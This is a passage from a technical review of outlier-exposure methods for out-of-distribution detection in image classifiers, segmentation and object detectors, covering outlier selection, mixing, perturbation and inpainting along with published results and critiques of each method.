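With $q = 0$, this is hardest-first selection. In the example above, setting $q = 0.25$ skips the wolf and the fox and picks the tractor and the bear.

NTOM trains on the selected images as they are. ATOM also perturbs half of them slightly to make them look more familiar, which prepares the classifier for deliberate attacks. On unaltered test images from six datasets, with ID inputs as the positive class, outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 3.7% for CIFAR-10 and 49.2% for CIFAR-100. NTOM averaged 1.9% and 36.9%, and ATOM averaged 1.7% and 32.3%.

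Those comparisons mix the effect of selection with that of a different loss. A better test is to keep ATOM's training and change only the choice of outliers:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 51.5% |
| $q = 0$ (hardest quarter) | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| $q = 0.125$ | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| $q = 0.25$ | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| $q = 0.5$ | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| $q = 0.75$ (easiest quarter) | 5.4% | 38.6% |

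The hardest quarter was not the best choice for either dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates of CIFAR photographs in the pool, 80 Million Tiny Images. When they used ImageNet-RC, a collection of shrunken ImageNet photographs with far fewer of these duplicates, $q = 0$ worked best.

The CIFAR-100 column suggests that much of ATOM's benefit on that dataset comes from avoiding ID-like images. Even the easiest quarter of outliers beat random selection by 13 points, which difficulty can't explain. Difficulty probably helps too, since the hardest quarter also beat random selection, though it should contain a larger share of near-duplicates.

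Having to choose $q$ is a practical weakness. Chen and colleagues used validation outliers to choose 0.5 for CIFAR-100, but 0.125 would have given an FPR95 five points lower.

Selection made a larger difference under attack. When Chen and colleagues made tiny changes to the OOD test images to fool each detector, the FPR95 of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 rose to 99.9%. With ATOM's training, it was 44.3% using random outliers and 20.6% using selected ones.

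### Staying near the boundary: POEM

Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, look for outliers that the detector is unsure about. They feed the classifier's features $\phi(x)$ into a separate linear model, which outputs an outlier logit $w^{\top}\phi(x)$. A logit of zero means a 50% probability of being an outlier, so they define the boundary score as

$$G(x) = -\,|w^{\top}\phi(x)|$$

and select the candidates with the highest scores. If the reject probabilities in the example came from this linear model, the bulldozer (logit 0.20) and the bear (−0.41) would win. The wolf, at −2.94, would be far down the list. POEM can therefore avoid a mislabelled husky, but it also passes over real outliers that the detector confidently takes for ID images.

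The linear model is Bayesian, which means that it has a probability distribution over the weights $w$ instead of a single best estimate:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2}A^{-1}\Phi y,\; A^{-1}\big), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \Sigma^{-1}$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the features of recent training images, and $y$ contains their target logits, 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images. $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $w$ before any data, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets. (The paper calls $A$ the posterior covariance, but it is the inverse of that covariance.)

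Each epoch then works as follows:

1. Draw one $w$ from the distribution.
2. Draw 400,000 candidates from the pool and compute their boundary scores.
3. Keep the 50,000 candidates with the highest scores.
4. Train the classifier for one epoch with energy margins.
5. Store the new features, discard those from more than four epochs ago and update the distribution.

Drawing $w$ at random is called Thompson sampling, and it lets the program try images it would otherwise ignore. Suppose an image has one active feature with a value of 2, and the weight on that feature has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The average logit is 3, so the image looks like an easy outlier. But in about one epoch in fifteen, the drawn weight lies between −0.25 and 0.25, which puts the logit within 0.5 of zero and makes the image a strong candidate. This would practically never happen if the standard deviation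 were 0.1, so the program explores more when it is less certain about the weights.

The POEM paper gives energy margins of $m_{in} = -7$ and $m_{out} = -25$, which appear to be swapped. With those values, an ID image and an outlier could both have an energy of −15 without any penalty, so the margins are worth checking before implementing POEM from the paper.

With ImageNet-RC as the pool, POEM had an average FPR95 of 2.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.6% for the same energy loss with random outliers. The CIFAR-100 results come with training times (ID inputs positive):

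| Selection | FPR95 | AUROC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, energy loss | 19.3% | 96.7% | 5.0 hours |
| Random, energy loss, three times as many outliers | 19.2% | 97.2% | 8.9 hours |
| NTOM | 20.0% | 96.3% | 7.4 hours |
| POEM | 15.1% | 97.8% | 10.3 hours |

POEM doubled the training time, and scoring candidate outliers probably accounts for most of the increase. Training on an image takes roughly three times as long as scoring it, because the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass. An epoch with 50,000 ID images and 50,000 outliers therefore takes about as long as scoring 300,000 images. Scoring 400,000 candidates as well would make the epoch 2.3 times as long.

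Stopping selection before the end of training reduced the total time to 7.9 hours and gave an AUROC of 97.3%. Tripling the number of random outliers gave an only slightly lower AUROC but did not improve the FPR95.

Part of POEM's advantage over NTOM comes from its energy loss. When Ming and colleagues combined POEM's selection with NTOM's reject-class loss, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 17.1%. Selection therefore accounts for 2.9 points of the difference between POEM and NTOM, and the energy loss accounts for the other 2.0.

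Halving POEM's pool of candidate outliers on CIFAR-10 raised the FPR95 from 2.5% to 4.2%, close to the result with random outliers, so POEM may need many candidates to be useful. Ming and colleagues call the method insensitive to pool size because the AUROC barely changed.

### One outlier per cluster: DOS

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) object in *DOS* that selecting only by difficulty favours certain kinds of image. They divided TinyImages300k into six clusters and found that hardest-first selection took nearly twice as many images from one cluster as from another. A classifier they trained on outliers from a single cluster also did much worse than one trained on equal numbers from all six. This confirms that diversity matters, but using only one cluster is a far more extreme imbalance than two to one, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much hardest-first selection harms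 performance.

Their method, DOS (Diverse Outlier Sampling), selects outliers at every training step instead of once per epoch:

1. Take the next group of candidates from the pool.
2. Compute their features and scale each feature vector to length 1.
3. Divide the candidates into $k$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around $k$ centres so that the squared distances to the centres are small.
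4. Pick the candidate with the lowest reject probability in each cluster.
5. Train on these $k$ outliers and a batch of ID images, using a reject class.

The scaling in step 2 matters because confident predictions tend to have longer feature vectors. Without it, k-means might put (8, 6) and (0.8, 0.6) in different clusters, although they differ only in length.

Jiang and colleagues tested the rules on CIFAR-100 with two pools. The table gives the average FPR95 over six test sets (ID inputs positive):

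| Method | TinyImages300k | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, random | 47.1% | 10.0% |
| Energy margins, random | 37.7% | 9.4% |
| NTOM | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| POEM | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| DOS | 24.4% | 3.2% |

DOS was clearly the best with both pools. With TinyImages300k, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.5%, almost the same as after ordinary training (75.6%). The gain of 25.79 points in the abstract is relative to NTOM. The gain over random outliers and energy margins is 13.3 points.

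The gain with TinyImages300k was also uneven. Compared with outlier exposure, DOS cut the FPR95 from 45.7% to 8.2% on the resized version of LSUN but raised it from 54.7% to 59.6% on Places365. Both datasets contain photographs of scenes, so the detector may be responding partly to how the LSUN images were resized.

NTOM and POEM beat random selection with ImageNet-RC but not with TinyImages300k. With TinyImages300k, both also did slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance, a post-hoc score (49.4%). POEM's accuracy with that pool fell to 63.4%, possibly because it selected images too similar to the ID classes. The energy loss with random outliers also lowered accuracy, to 68.7%, so selection isn't the only possible cause.

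The pool of outliers mattered more than the selection rule. Outliers chosen at random from ImageNet-RC gave an FPR95 of 10.0%, less than half the rate DOS gave with TinyImages300k. A developer with time for only one improvement should probably look for a better pool.

Clustering at every step adds computation. Jiang and colleagues report that DOS partly makes up for this by needing fewer epochs to converge.

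### When harder outliers don't help

Hendrycks and colleagues found the earliest evidence against always preferring hard outliers in a 2018 experiment with online hard example mining. The method improved detection on the hardest images but slightly weakened it on noise images, though they gave no figures for either effect. Detection on noise images probably weakened because the easy outliers that had been keeping confidence low on them lost some of their influence.

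Two later results suggest that moderately difficult outliers are the most useful. PSA did badly with only the easiest outliers, and TaylorOE did well while almost ignoring the hardest.

POEM also did poorly in a later comparison. Shen and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 17.8% for POEM on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for outlier exposure. Although their paper is from 2026, they took both figures from a 2023 paper on another method, DivOE, and did not run POEM again. The setup differed from POEM's own in several ways:

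| | Ming and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DenseNet-101 | WideResNet-40-2 |
| Training with outliers | 100 epochs | 10 epochs of fine-tuning |
| Pool | ImageNet-RC | Tiny ImageNet |
| Test sets | Six, including house numbers | Five, without house numbers |
| FPR95, outlier exposure | 9.66% | 13.76% |
| FPR95, energy margins, random | 4.62% | 18.15% |
| FPR95, POEM | 2.54% | 17.81% |

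POEM uses the energy loss, so the fairest comparison is with random outliers and the same loss. In the later setup the two differ by 0.34 points, less than the standard deviation of POEM's results (0.78). Selection made no measurable difference there, and the gap between POEM and outlier exposure comes from the loss. The ImageNet-1K results are similar, at 67.8% for POEM, 66.9% for random outliers with energy margins and 61.9% for outlier exposure.

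The smaller pool may explain why selection stopped helping. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so choosing 50,000 per epoch would use half the pool, compared with an eighth of the candidates in POEM's own experiments. Ten epochs also leave little time for the linear model to learn where the boundary is. Running POEM and random selection with the energy loss on both pools, for 10 and 100 epochs, would show whether pool size or training length matters.

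### When selection is worth its cost

Random selection is the sensible default for a short fine-tuning run with around 50,000 outliers. It worked well at that size in 2018, and a small pool leaves little to select from.

Selection is more promising when the pool has several hundred thousand clean images and training lasts for many epochs. A developer can check whether selection is likely to help by training briefly with random outliers and then computing the outlier loss on a few thousand other images from the pool. If the loss is well above $\ln K$ for many of them, random batches still contain plenty to learn from. If it is that high for only a few per cent, selection could avoid a lot of wasted training, but the developer needs to inspect those images first.

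Based on the available results, DOS is the best rule to try first, although those results come from its own developers. Neither DOS nor hardest-first selection protects against ID images in the pool. If cleaning the pool isn't practical, NTOM with $q$ above zero is simple to implement and skips the candidates that look most like ID images.

Any trial should include a run with random outliers that uses the same loss and takes the same total time, since selection can double training time. Filling part of each batch with random outliers is a simple precaution against the classifier failing on easy cases, and testing it on noise and blank images will show whether the precaution works.

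## Mixing, perturbing and pasting borrowed examples

A developer can only select outliers that are already in the pool. A bird classifier may later receive a species it wasn't trained on, and a pool of furniture, food and vehicles contains nothing similar. The developer can try to fill such gaps by blending the outliers with other images, changing them in whatever way makes the classifier handle them worst, or pasting them into familiar scenes.

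### Blending outliers with familiar images: MixOE

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) showed that detectors can be much worse at catching new classes from the same collection than images from other collections. They took four collections of photographs (aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds), used 90 to 200 classes from each as ID data and held out another 12 to 55 for testing. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, most detectors caught more than about 80% of the images from the other three collections. In three of the four collections, every detector caught less than 30% of the images from held-out classes. Outlier exposure and energy margins improved detection of images from other collections but did not reliably beat the plain MSP on the held-out classes.

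A two-dimensional map of the classifier's features suggested why. The training outliers surrounded the images from other collections, but many images of held-out classes lay close to the known classes or among them, where there were hardly any training outliers.

MixOE fills this space with blends. At each training step, the program pairs an ID image $x_{in}$ with an outlier $x_{out}$, picks a share $a$ between 0 and 1, and mixes both the images and their targets:

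$$\tilde{x} = a\,x_{in} + (1-a)\,x_{out}, \qquad \tilde{y} = a\,y_{in} + (1-a)\,\mathcal{U}$$

Here $y_{in}$ gives probability 1 to the correct class. With ten classes and $a = 0.7$, the target for the correct class is $0.7 + 0.3/10 = 0.73$, and the target for each of the other nine is 0.03. If the classifier gives the correct class 0.95, the gradient on its logit is 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22, compared with 0.85 under a uniform target. If the classifier gives it 0.60, the gradient is −0.13, and training raises that probability. A second version of MixOE pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and sets $a$ to the share of the area that comes from the in-distribution image.

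The targets rest on the questionable assumption that a bird becomes harder to recognise in proportion to how much of another image is mixed in. A bird photograph with 30% of a teapot blended in still shows the bird clearly. When the teapot is pasted in instead, a rectangle covering 30% of the image may hide the bird's head or only the sky behind it, but the target is 0.73 either way. A half-transparent teapot also looks nothing like a new species, which may differ from a known one only in the colour of its beak. MixOE can therefore help only if blends and new species produce similar features, and the direct evidence for that is the two-dimensional map.

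Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning with MixOE matched or beat other methods on all four collections. MixOE did less well on ordinary benchmarks when Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*. Its average FPR95 (ID inputs positive) was about the same as outlier exposure's on CIFAR-10 (13.6% against 13.8%), but worse on CIFAR-100 (35.3% against 27.7%) and ImageNet (70.1% against 61.9%). They attribute the weaker results to MixOE's design for fine-grained classes.

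A later comparison on ImageNet-200 doesn't fit that explanation well. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* that MixOE did worse than outlier exposure on near-OOD images (68.4% against 59.1%, where lower is better) and better on far-OOD images (50.5% against 55.0%), the reverse of what its design would suggest. MixOE had the highest classification accuracy in the comparison, 86.4% against 85.8% after ordinary training. Its blends keep part of the class label, so they probably also serve as extra training data for classification.

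### Blending outliers with each other: diverseMix

Yao and colleagues leave the ID images alone and blend pairs of outliers, keeping the usual outlier loss. They justify this with a bound on the error of a detector $h$, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{error}(h) \le \hat{\epsilon}(h) + \epsilon(h, h^*_{aux}) + \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}^*_{aux}} \epsilon(h', h^*_{ood}) + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} + \beta$$

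The term $\hat{\epsilon}(h)$ is the error on the $M$ training examples, and $\epsilon(h, h^*_{aux})$ measures how far $h$ is from an ideal detector for the training distribution. The term $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H})$ measures the complexity of the set of available detectors, and $\beta$ is a constant.

More diverse outliers can lower the supremum by ruling out detectors. $\mathcal{H}^*_{aux}$ contains every detector that is ideal for the training distribution, and the supremum is the largest disagreement between any of them and the best detector for the inputs met in use. Suppose three detectors all separate CIFAR-10 perfectly from pictures of furniture, but disagree with the best detector on 5%, 20% and 40% of the inputs met in use. Training on furniture could produce any of them, so the supremum is 40%. If adding pictures of food rules out the third detector, the supremum falls to 20%.

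The theorem states that a more diverse outlier set gives an upper bound that is no higher. It relies on several assumptions:

- Every training outlier really is OOD, so the pool has no contamination.
- The more diverse set contains everything in the old one, plus new classes.
- A detector that is ideal for all OOD inputs is also ideal for the training outliers, which requires a flexible enough network.
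- Training brings the error on the training data close to its minimum, and the complexity term stays the same.

For blending, Yao and colleagues also assume that a mixture of two classes belongs to neither, unless one image makes up nearly all of it. Their theorem then follows because the set of possible blends includes the original outliers. But the theorem shows only that the bound on the detector's error doesn't rise. The actual error could still go up, and a blend of two outliers could in principle look like a familiar class.

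One of their experiments supports the emphasis on diversity more directly. They first reduced the number of outliers while keeping all 1,000 categories, and performance on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly stable. They then fixed the number of outliers at 10% of the pool and reduced the number of categories, and every method got significantly worse. This separates the effect of diversity from that of size, which the 2018 comparison of CIFAR-100 subsets did not do.

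Instead of drawing the mixing share from a fixed distribution, diverseMix favours the outlier that the classifier currently finds more familiar:

$$a \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\hat{s}_i\alpha,\; \hat{s}_j\alpha), \qquad \hat{s}_i = \frac{e^{S(x_i)/T}}{e^{S(x_i)/T} + e^{S(x_j)/T}}$$

$S$ is a familiarity score, such as minus the energy, and $a$ is the share of $x_i$ in the blend. This Beta distribution has mean $\hat{s}_i$, so with scores of 8 and 6 and $T = 2$, the more familiar outlier makes up 73% of the blend on average. The parameter $\alpha$ controls the spread. When it is small, most draws of $a$ fall near 0 or 1, so the outliers are barely mixed.

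Each training step scores a batch of outliers, shuffles a copy of the batch, blends each outlier with its counterpart in the shuffled copy and trains on the results. Scoring adds one forward pass over the outliers, which should lengthen training by roughly a sixth if the in-distribution and outlier batches are the same size.

Yao and colleagues compared several changes to the outliers, with ImageNet-RC as the pool (average FPR95, ID inputs positive):

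| Change to the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.7% | 19.9% |
| Pasted rectangles | 5.8% | 16.0% |
| Blending with a fixed distribution | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| diverseMix | 1.9% | 8.5% |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary blending provides about half of the gain, and the adaptive mixing share provides the other half. Yao and colleagues report that diverseMix achieves relative improvements of 24.4% and 43.8% over POEM, and their POEM figures match those that Ming and colleagues published in 2022. The rows above are a better test because they differ only in how the outliers are treated.

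On ImageNet-200, diverseMix had a far-OOD FPR95 of 48.6%, compared with 55.0% for outlier exposure, but it did slightly worse on near-OOD images (59.8% against 59.1%). Yao and colleagues speculate that the blends resemble far-OOD data more than near-OOD data. Blending furniture with food gives the classifier more kinds of unfamiliar image, but there is no reason to expect a blend to resemble a new bird species.

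### Climbing the outlier loss: DivOE

DivOE, the method of Zhu and colleagues, changes an outlier's pixels in whichever direction makes the classifier more confident about it. It repeats the following step several times:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(\mathcal{U}; f(x^{(t)}))\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows how the outlier loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount $\eta$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of where it started.

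For example, if three pixels have values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), the gradient is (0.3, −0.02, 0.1), $\eta = 0.02$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, one step gives (0.52, 0.18, 0.82). If the gradient's signs stay the same, three steps would move each value by 0.06, but the projection limits the change to 0.05, giving (0.55, 0.15, 0.85).

DivOE alters only a fraction $r$ of each outlier batch (half in the tests of $\epsilon$) and trains on both the altered and unaltered images. As printed, its loss adds the average over the unaltered outliers to the average over the altered ones. This doubles the total weight on outliers relative to outlier exposure at the same $\lambda$, so a fair comparison should also include outlier exposure with a larger $\lambda$.

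DivOE brought small but consistent gains, lowering the average FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet, while accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points. Adding it to energy margins or POEM lowered their FPR95 by 1.5 to 3.2 points. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, DivOE was slightly better than outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 (18.9% against 19.5%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (11.4% against 9.7%).

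The extra steps take time because each one needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels. Five steps on half the outliers could nearly double the training time if the ID and outlier batches are the same size. Blending takes much less time.

### A shared budget for movement: DAL

DivOE sets the same limit on how far each image can move. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAL (Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning), which instead limits the average movement over all the outliers.

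The limit uses the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the outliers contains every distribution within $\rho$ of theirs. With $\rho = 1$, all the outliers can move by 1, half of them by 2 while the rest stay in place, or a tenth of them by 10 while the rest stay in place. DAL searches the ball for the distribution with the highest outlier loss and trains the classifier on it.

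A bound on the loss motivates this choice. For a classifier trained with ordinary outlier exposure on many examples, the loss on ID data plus $\lambda$ times the loss on real OOD inputs is, with high probability, at most about

$$\min_{w}\big(R_{in}(w) + \lambda R_{aux}(w)\big) + \lambda L\, W(D_{ood}, D_{aux})$$

$R_{in}$ and $R_{aux}$ are the expected losses on ID data and training outliers. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the training outliers and the real OOD inputs, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the outlier loss can change with distance. The closest distribution in the ball is up to $\rho$ nearer to the real OOD inputs than the original outliers are. If the real OOD distribution lies inside the ball, the loss on that distribution can't exceed the worst-case loss that DAL minimises.

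A larger radius covers more distributions, but once $\rho$ is as large as the distance from the outliers to the ID data, the ball contains the ID distribution, and the outlier term may train the classifier to make uniform predictions on familiar inputs. Some outliers can reach the ID data at a smaller radius, because $\rho$ limits only the average distance that outliers move, so a few can move much farther than the rest.

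Searching over all distributions directly is impossible, but a duality theorem turns the problem into a separate search for each outlier. Each outlier $x$ moves to the point $x'$ that maximises

$$H(\mathcal{U}; f(x')) - \gamma\, c(x', x)$$

where $c$ is the distance moved and $\gamma$ is a price per unit of distance. Suppose moving an outlier by 2 raises its loss from 2.4 to 3.4. At a price of 0.3, the gain of 1.0 exceeds the cost of 0.6, so the move is worthwhile. At a price of 0.6 it isn't. The program raises the price when the average movement exceeds $\rho$ and lowers it when the movement falls short.

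DAL searches over features, starting from a small random shift and taking a few gradient steps. This adds only a moderate amount of computation, because the steps don't run back through the whole network. Wang and colleagues report that DAL's average FPR95 on the CIFAR benchmarks was 2.0 to 13.5 points lower than that of outlier exposure. However, a developer can't tell by looking at a shifted feature vector whether it still represents an outlier.

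### Perturbing the weights: DOE

DOE (Distributional-agnostic Outlier Exposure) changes the network instead of the outliers. In Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, the argument starts from a simple identity. If a layer multiplies its input $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, then

$$W(I + \alpha A)\,z = W(z + \alpha A z)$$

so changing the weights has the same effect as changing the input. With weights (2, 1) and input (1, 3), the output is 5. Raising the first weight to 2.2 gives 5.2, and so does keeping the weights and raising the first input value to 1.1.

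At each step, DOE looks for the small weight change that makes the network's handling of the outliers worst. It measures this by regret, the loss on the outliers minus the lowest loss that any network could reach on them. That minimum is too expensive to compute, so DOE multiplies all the logits by a factor $\sigma$ and uses the squared derivative of the outlier loss at $\sigma = 1$, which works out as

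$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(f_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\big)\, z_k\Big)^2$$

with $z_k$ again denoting the logits. For the logits (4, 1, 0) used earlier, this is about 4.5. For three equal logits it is zero.

DOE takes one gradient step to find the weight change, scales it to a fixed length and averages it with the changes from earlier steps. It then computes the outlier loss with the changed weights and the ordinary classification loss with the original weights. All the outliers in a batch share the same weight change, so DOE can't tailor the change to each image as DivOE does.

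The theory is less general than it looks because its proof that a weight change corresponds to a change in the pixels assumes that every weight matrix has an inverse. A CIFAR-10 classifier reduces 3,072 pixel values to ten logits, so at least some of its matrices can't have one. Wang and colleagues also assume that the implied images are still valid outliers because nothing in the regret pulls them towards ID data, but nothing in it prevents them from moving that way.

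They report that DOE lowered the average FPR95 by 7.3 points on CIFAR-10, 20.3 on CIFAR-100 and 14.0 on ImageNet compared with outlier exposure. When Zhu and colleagues ran it with Tiny ImageNet as the pool, DOE again had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (7.4% against 13.8%), but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (30.7% against 27.7%). The AUROC on CIFAR-100 improved from 91.9% to 93.1%. DOE also lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.4% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100, which is a large loss for a classifier whose inputs are mostly familiar.

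### One step down in energy

A simpler method from 2025 takes a single step on the pixels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier lower each outlier's energy, which makes it look more familiar to the detector:

$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x E(x)\big)$$

They then apply the usual outlier exposure loss to the altered image. (They abbreviate the method as AOE, but it is unrelated to the AOE of Wan and colleagues.) They used about 10,000 generated images as outliers, although the same step would work on borrowed ones.

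A control with random noise shows how much the direction of the step matters. With the energy score, the average FPR95 over eight test sets was (the paper doesn't say which class counts as positive):

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 28.9% | 42.4% |
| With random noise | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| With the energy step | 16.0% | 24.7% |

Random noise accounts for nearly the whole gain on CIFAR-10 and almost two thirds of it on CIFAR-100. This may be partly because two of the eight test sets consist of noise, which training on noisy outliers should make easier to recognise. Yao and colleagues, whose test sets included no noise, found that adding noise to the outliers made detection worse.

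The method has a clearer advantage against deliberate attacks. When the test outliers were altered most strongly, a classifier trained with ordinary outlier exposure did worse than random guessing on some datasets, while the one trained on altered outliers stayed well above chance. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0 point at any step size. Altering ID images in the same way, to raise their energy, significantly worsened performance.

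Several of these papers print formulas that would fail if implemented as written. The DivOE and DOE papers omit the logarithm from the outlier loss, which makes the loss a constant with no gradient. Botschen and colleagues print the loss with the opposite sign, so minimising it would reward confident predictions on outliers. The DAL algorithm appears to swap the minimum and maximum in its penalty weight update, which would always set the weight to zero.

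### Pasting objects into familiar scenes

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a car's camera may show a familiar street with one unfamiliar object in it. Training a network for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, therefore requires outliers that cover only part of the image. They can come from COCO and ADE20K, two collections of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The developer excludes objects from classes the network already knows, such as cars and people, then cuts out a remaining object along its outline and pastes it into a street scene.

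The loss then works pixel by pixel. Let $I$ be the pixels that still show the original scene and $O$ the pixels of the pasted object:

$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} -\log f_{y_i}(i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} H(\mathcal{U}; f(i))$$

Here $f(i)$ is the prediction for pixel $i$ and $y_i$ its correct class. Separate averages matter because an object 50 pixels square covers only about 0.1% of a 2,048 × 1,024-pixel image, so it would have almost no influence on a single average over all pixels.

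Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, started with a network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. They retrained it with selected COCO images as outliers so that its predictions would have high entropy on unfamiliar pixels. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable. They report that flagging high-entropy pixels then worked clearly better than with the original network. A second, much simpler model (logistic regression) predicts whether each flagged segment is a false alarm.

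Directly maximising the entropy of the prediction, as the term "entropy maximisation" suggests, may work poorly because the gradient is very weak where the network is most confident. With ten classes and a top probability of 0.9991, the gradient on the top logit is about 0.008, compared with 0.90 for the cross-entropy $H(\mathcal{U}; f)$.

Pasting also creates an easy cue, much as a difference in resolution does for whole images. The pasted object may have a sharp outline, different lighting or compression, and no shadow, traces that a real obstacle lacks. Blurring the outline and matching the colours weakens the cue. A more reliable remedy is to cut out known objects as well, paste them into other scenes in the same way and keep their usual labels. The network can then no longer use the traces of pasting to tell whether an object is familiar.

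### Replacing objects by inpainting

Object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object, have a further problem. Ordinary training treats every unlabelled object as background, so a detector may draw no box around a sheep on the road, and without a box there is nothing to score. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, therefore add one class for all unfamiliar objects and train the detector to find them like any others. Their method, SynOE-OD, uses diffusion inpainting, in which a generative model fills part of an image to match a text prompt:

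1. ChatGPT lists 90 kinds of object that are unusual in a street, such as penguins, sofas and styrofoam.
2. The program picks a known object or a patch of empty road, and Stable Diffusion replaces it with an object from the list.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects by name, checks the result and draws a tighter box around the new object.
4. If the original object has come back, the program restores the original picture and label. If Grounding DINO finds nothing, it discards the box.
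5. The detector trains on the edited scenes with the additional class.

From the nuImages driving dataset, this produced 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 outliers.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the detectors on real obstacles and measured average precision (AP), which summarises precision over all levels of recall. They averaged it over ten requirements for how closely a predicted box must match the real one. The baseline is an existing method that asks Grounding DINO for unusual objects by name, without any outlier training:

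| Test set | Baseline | SynOE-OD, ResNet-50 | SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 48.5% | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 22.7% | 26.9% | 29.4% |
| Fishyscapes | 22.7% | 35.3% | 39.2% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because it uses the same kind of detector as the baseline. The abstract's 57.6% for RoadObstacle comes from a third detector with a larger network. The ResNet-50 column is also encouraging because its detector matched or beat the baseline even though it can't search for objects by name.

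False alarms remain common. On RoadObstacle, the ResNet-50 version found 474 of 557 obstacles but also drew 471 wrong boxes. A detector trained only on known objects found 142 obstacles and drew 144 wrong boxes.

Inpainting leaves traces too, and step 4 removes the regenerated cars that could have trained the detector to ignore those traces. But the test photographs contain no inpainting, so a detector that relied only on the traces would have failed on these photographs. The traces may still affect the detector somewhat. On LostAndFound, another set of real road hazards, AP fell from 36.1% after one epoch to 27.5% after four, while AP on known objects rose from about 34% to 41%. The detector may be gradually adapting to the look of inpainted objects, or it may be overfitting to known objects. Either way, the number of epochs should be chosen with both unfamiliar hazards and known objects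 in mind.

A few outliers were enough for most of the benefit. Ilyas and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and varied how many of the edited scenes they used (AP, ResNet-50):

| Edited scenes kept | Known objects | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.4% | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 46.4% | 26.1% | 29.9% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 48.2% | 26.2% | 30.4% |
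| 100% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.2% |

AP dropped mainly for rare classes that the program had painted over. It fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, but by only 0.7 for buses, another rare class, which the program never replaced. Leaving rare classes untouched is an easy way to reduce the drop.

Accurate labels mattered far more than the choice of objects. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 listed kinds of object that also occur in the test sets, AP for the ResNet-50 version fell by at most 1.5 points. When they skipped the tighter boxes of step 3, AP on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. Leaving 2,741 of the inpainted objects unlabeled cut AP on RoadAnomaly from 26.0% to 20.0%, because the detector learned to treat them as background.

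### When the change is too strong

Changes to pixels tend to fail by turning outliers into noise. Zhu and colleagues found that DivOE with a large $\epsilon$ did no better than ordinary outlier exposure, and that altering the whole batch could make detection worse. Botschen and colleagues found that performance rose with $\epsilon$, levelled off and then declined slightly, and that stronger multi-step attacks did worse than the single step. Even strongly altered images did not resemble ID data. Performance probably declined because the network learned to recognise the pattern of the alteration, as it did when Hendrycks and colleagues trained on noisy ID images.

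If the outlier loss falls quickly towards $\ln K$ on altered images but stays high on unaltered images from the same pool, the network has probably learned to recognise the alteration. The remedy is a smaller $\epsilon$ or a larger share of unaltered outliers. Values of $\epsilon$ don't carry over between programs that scale pixel values differently, so it helps to save and inspect a few dozen altered images.

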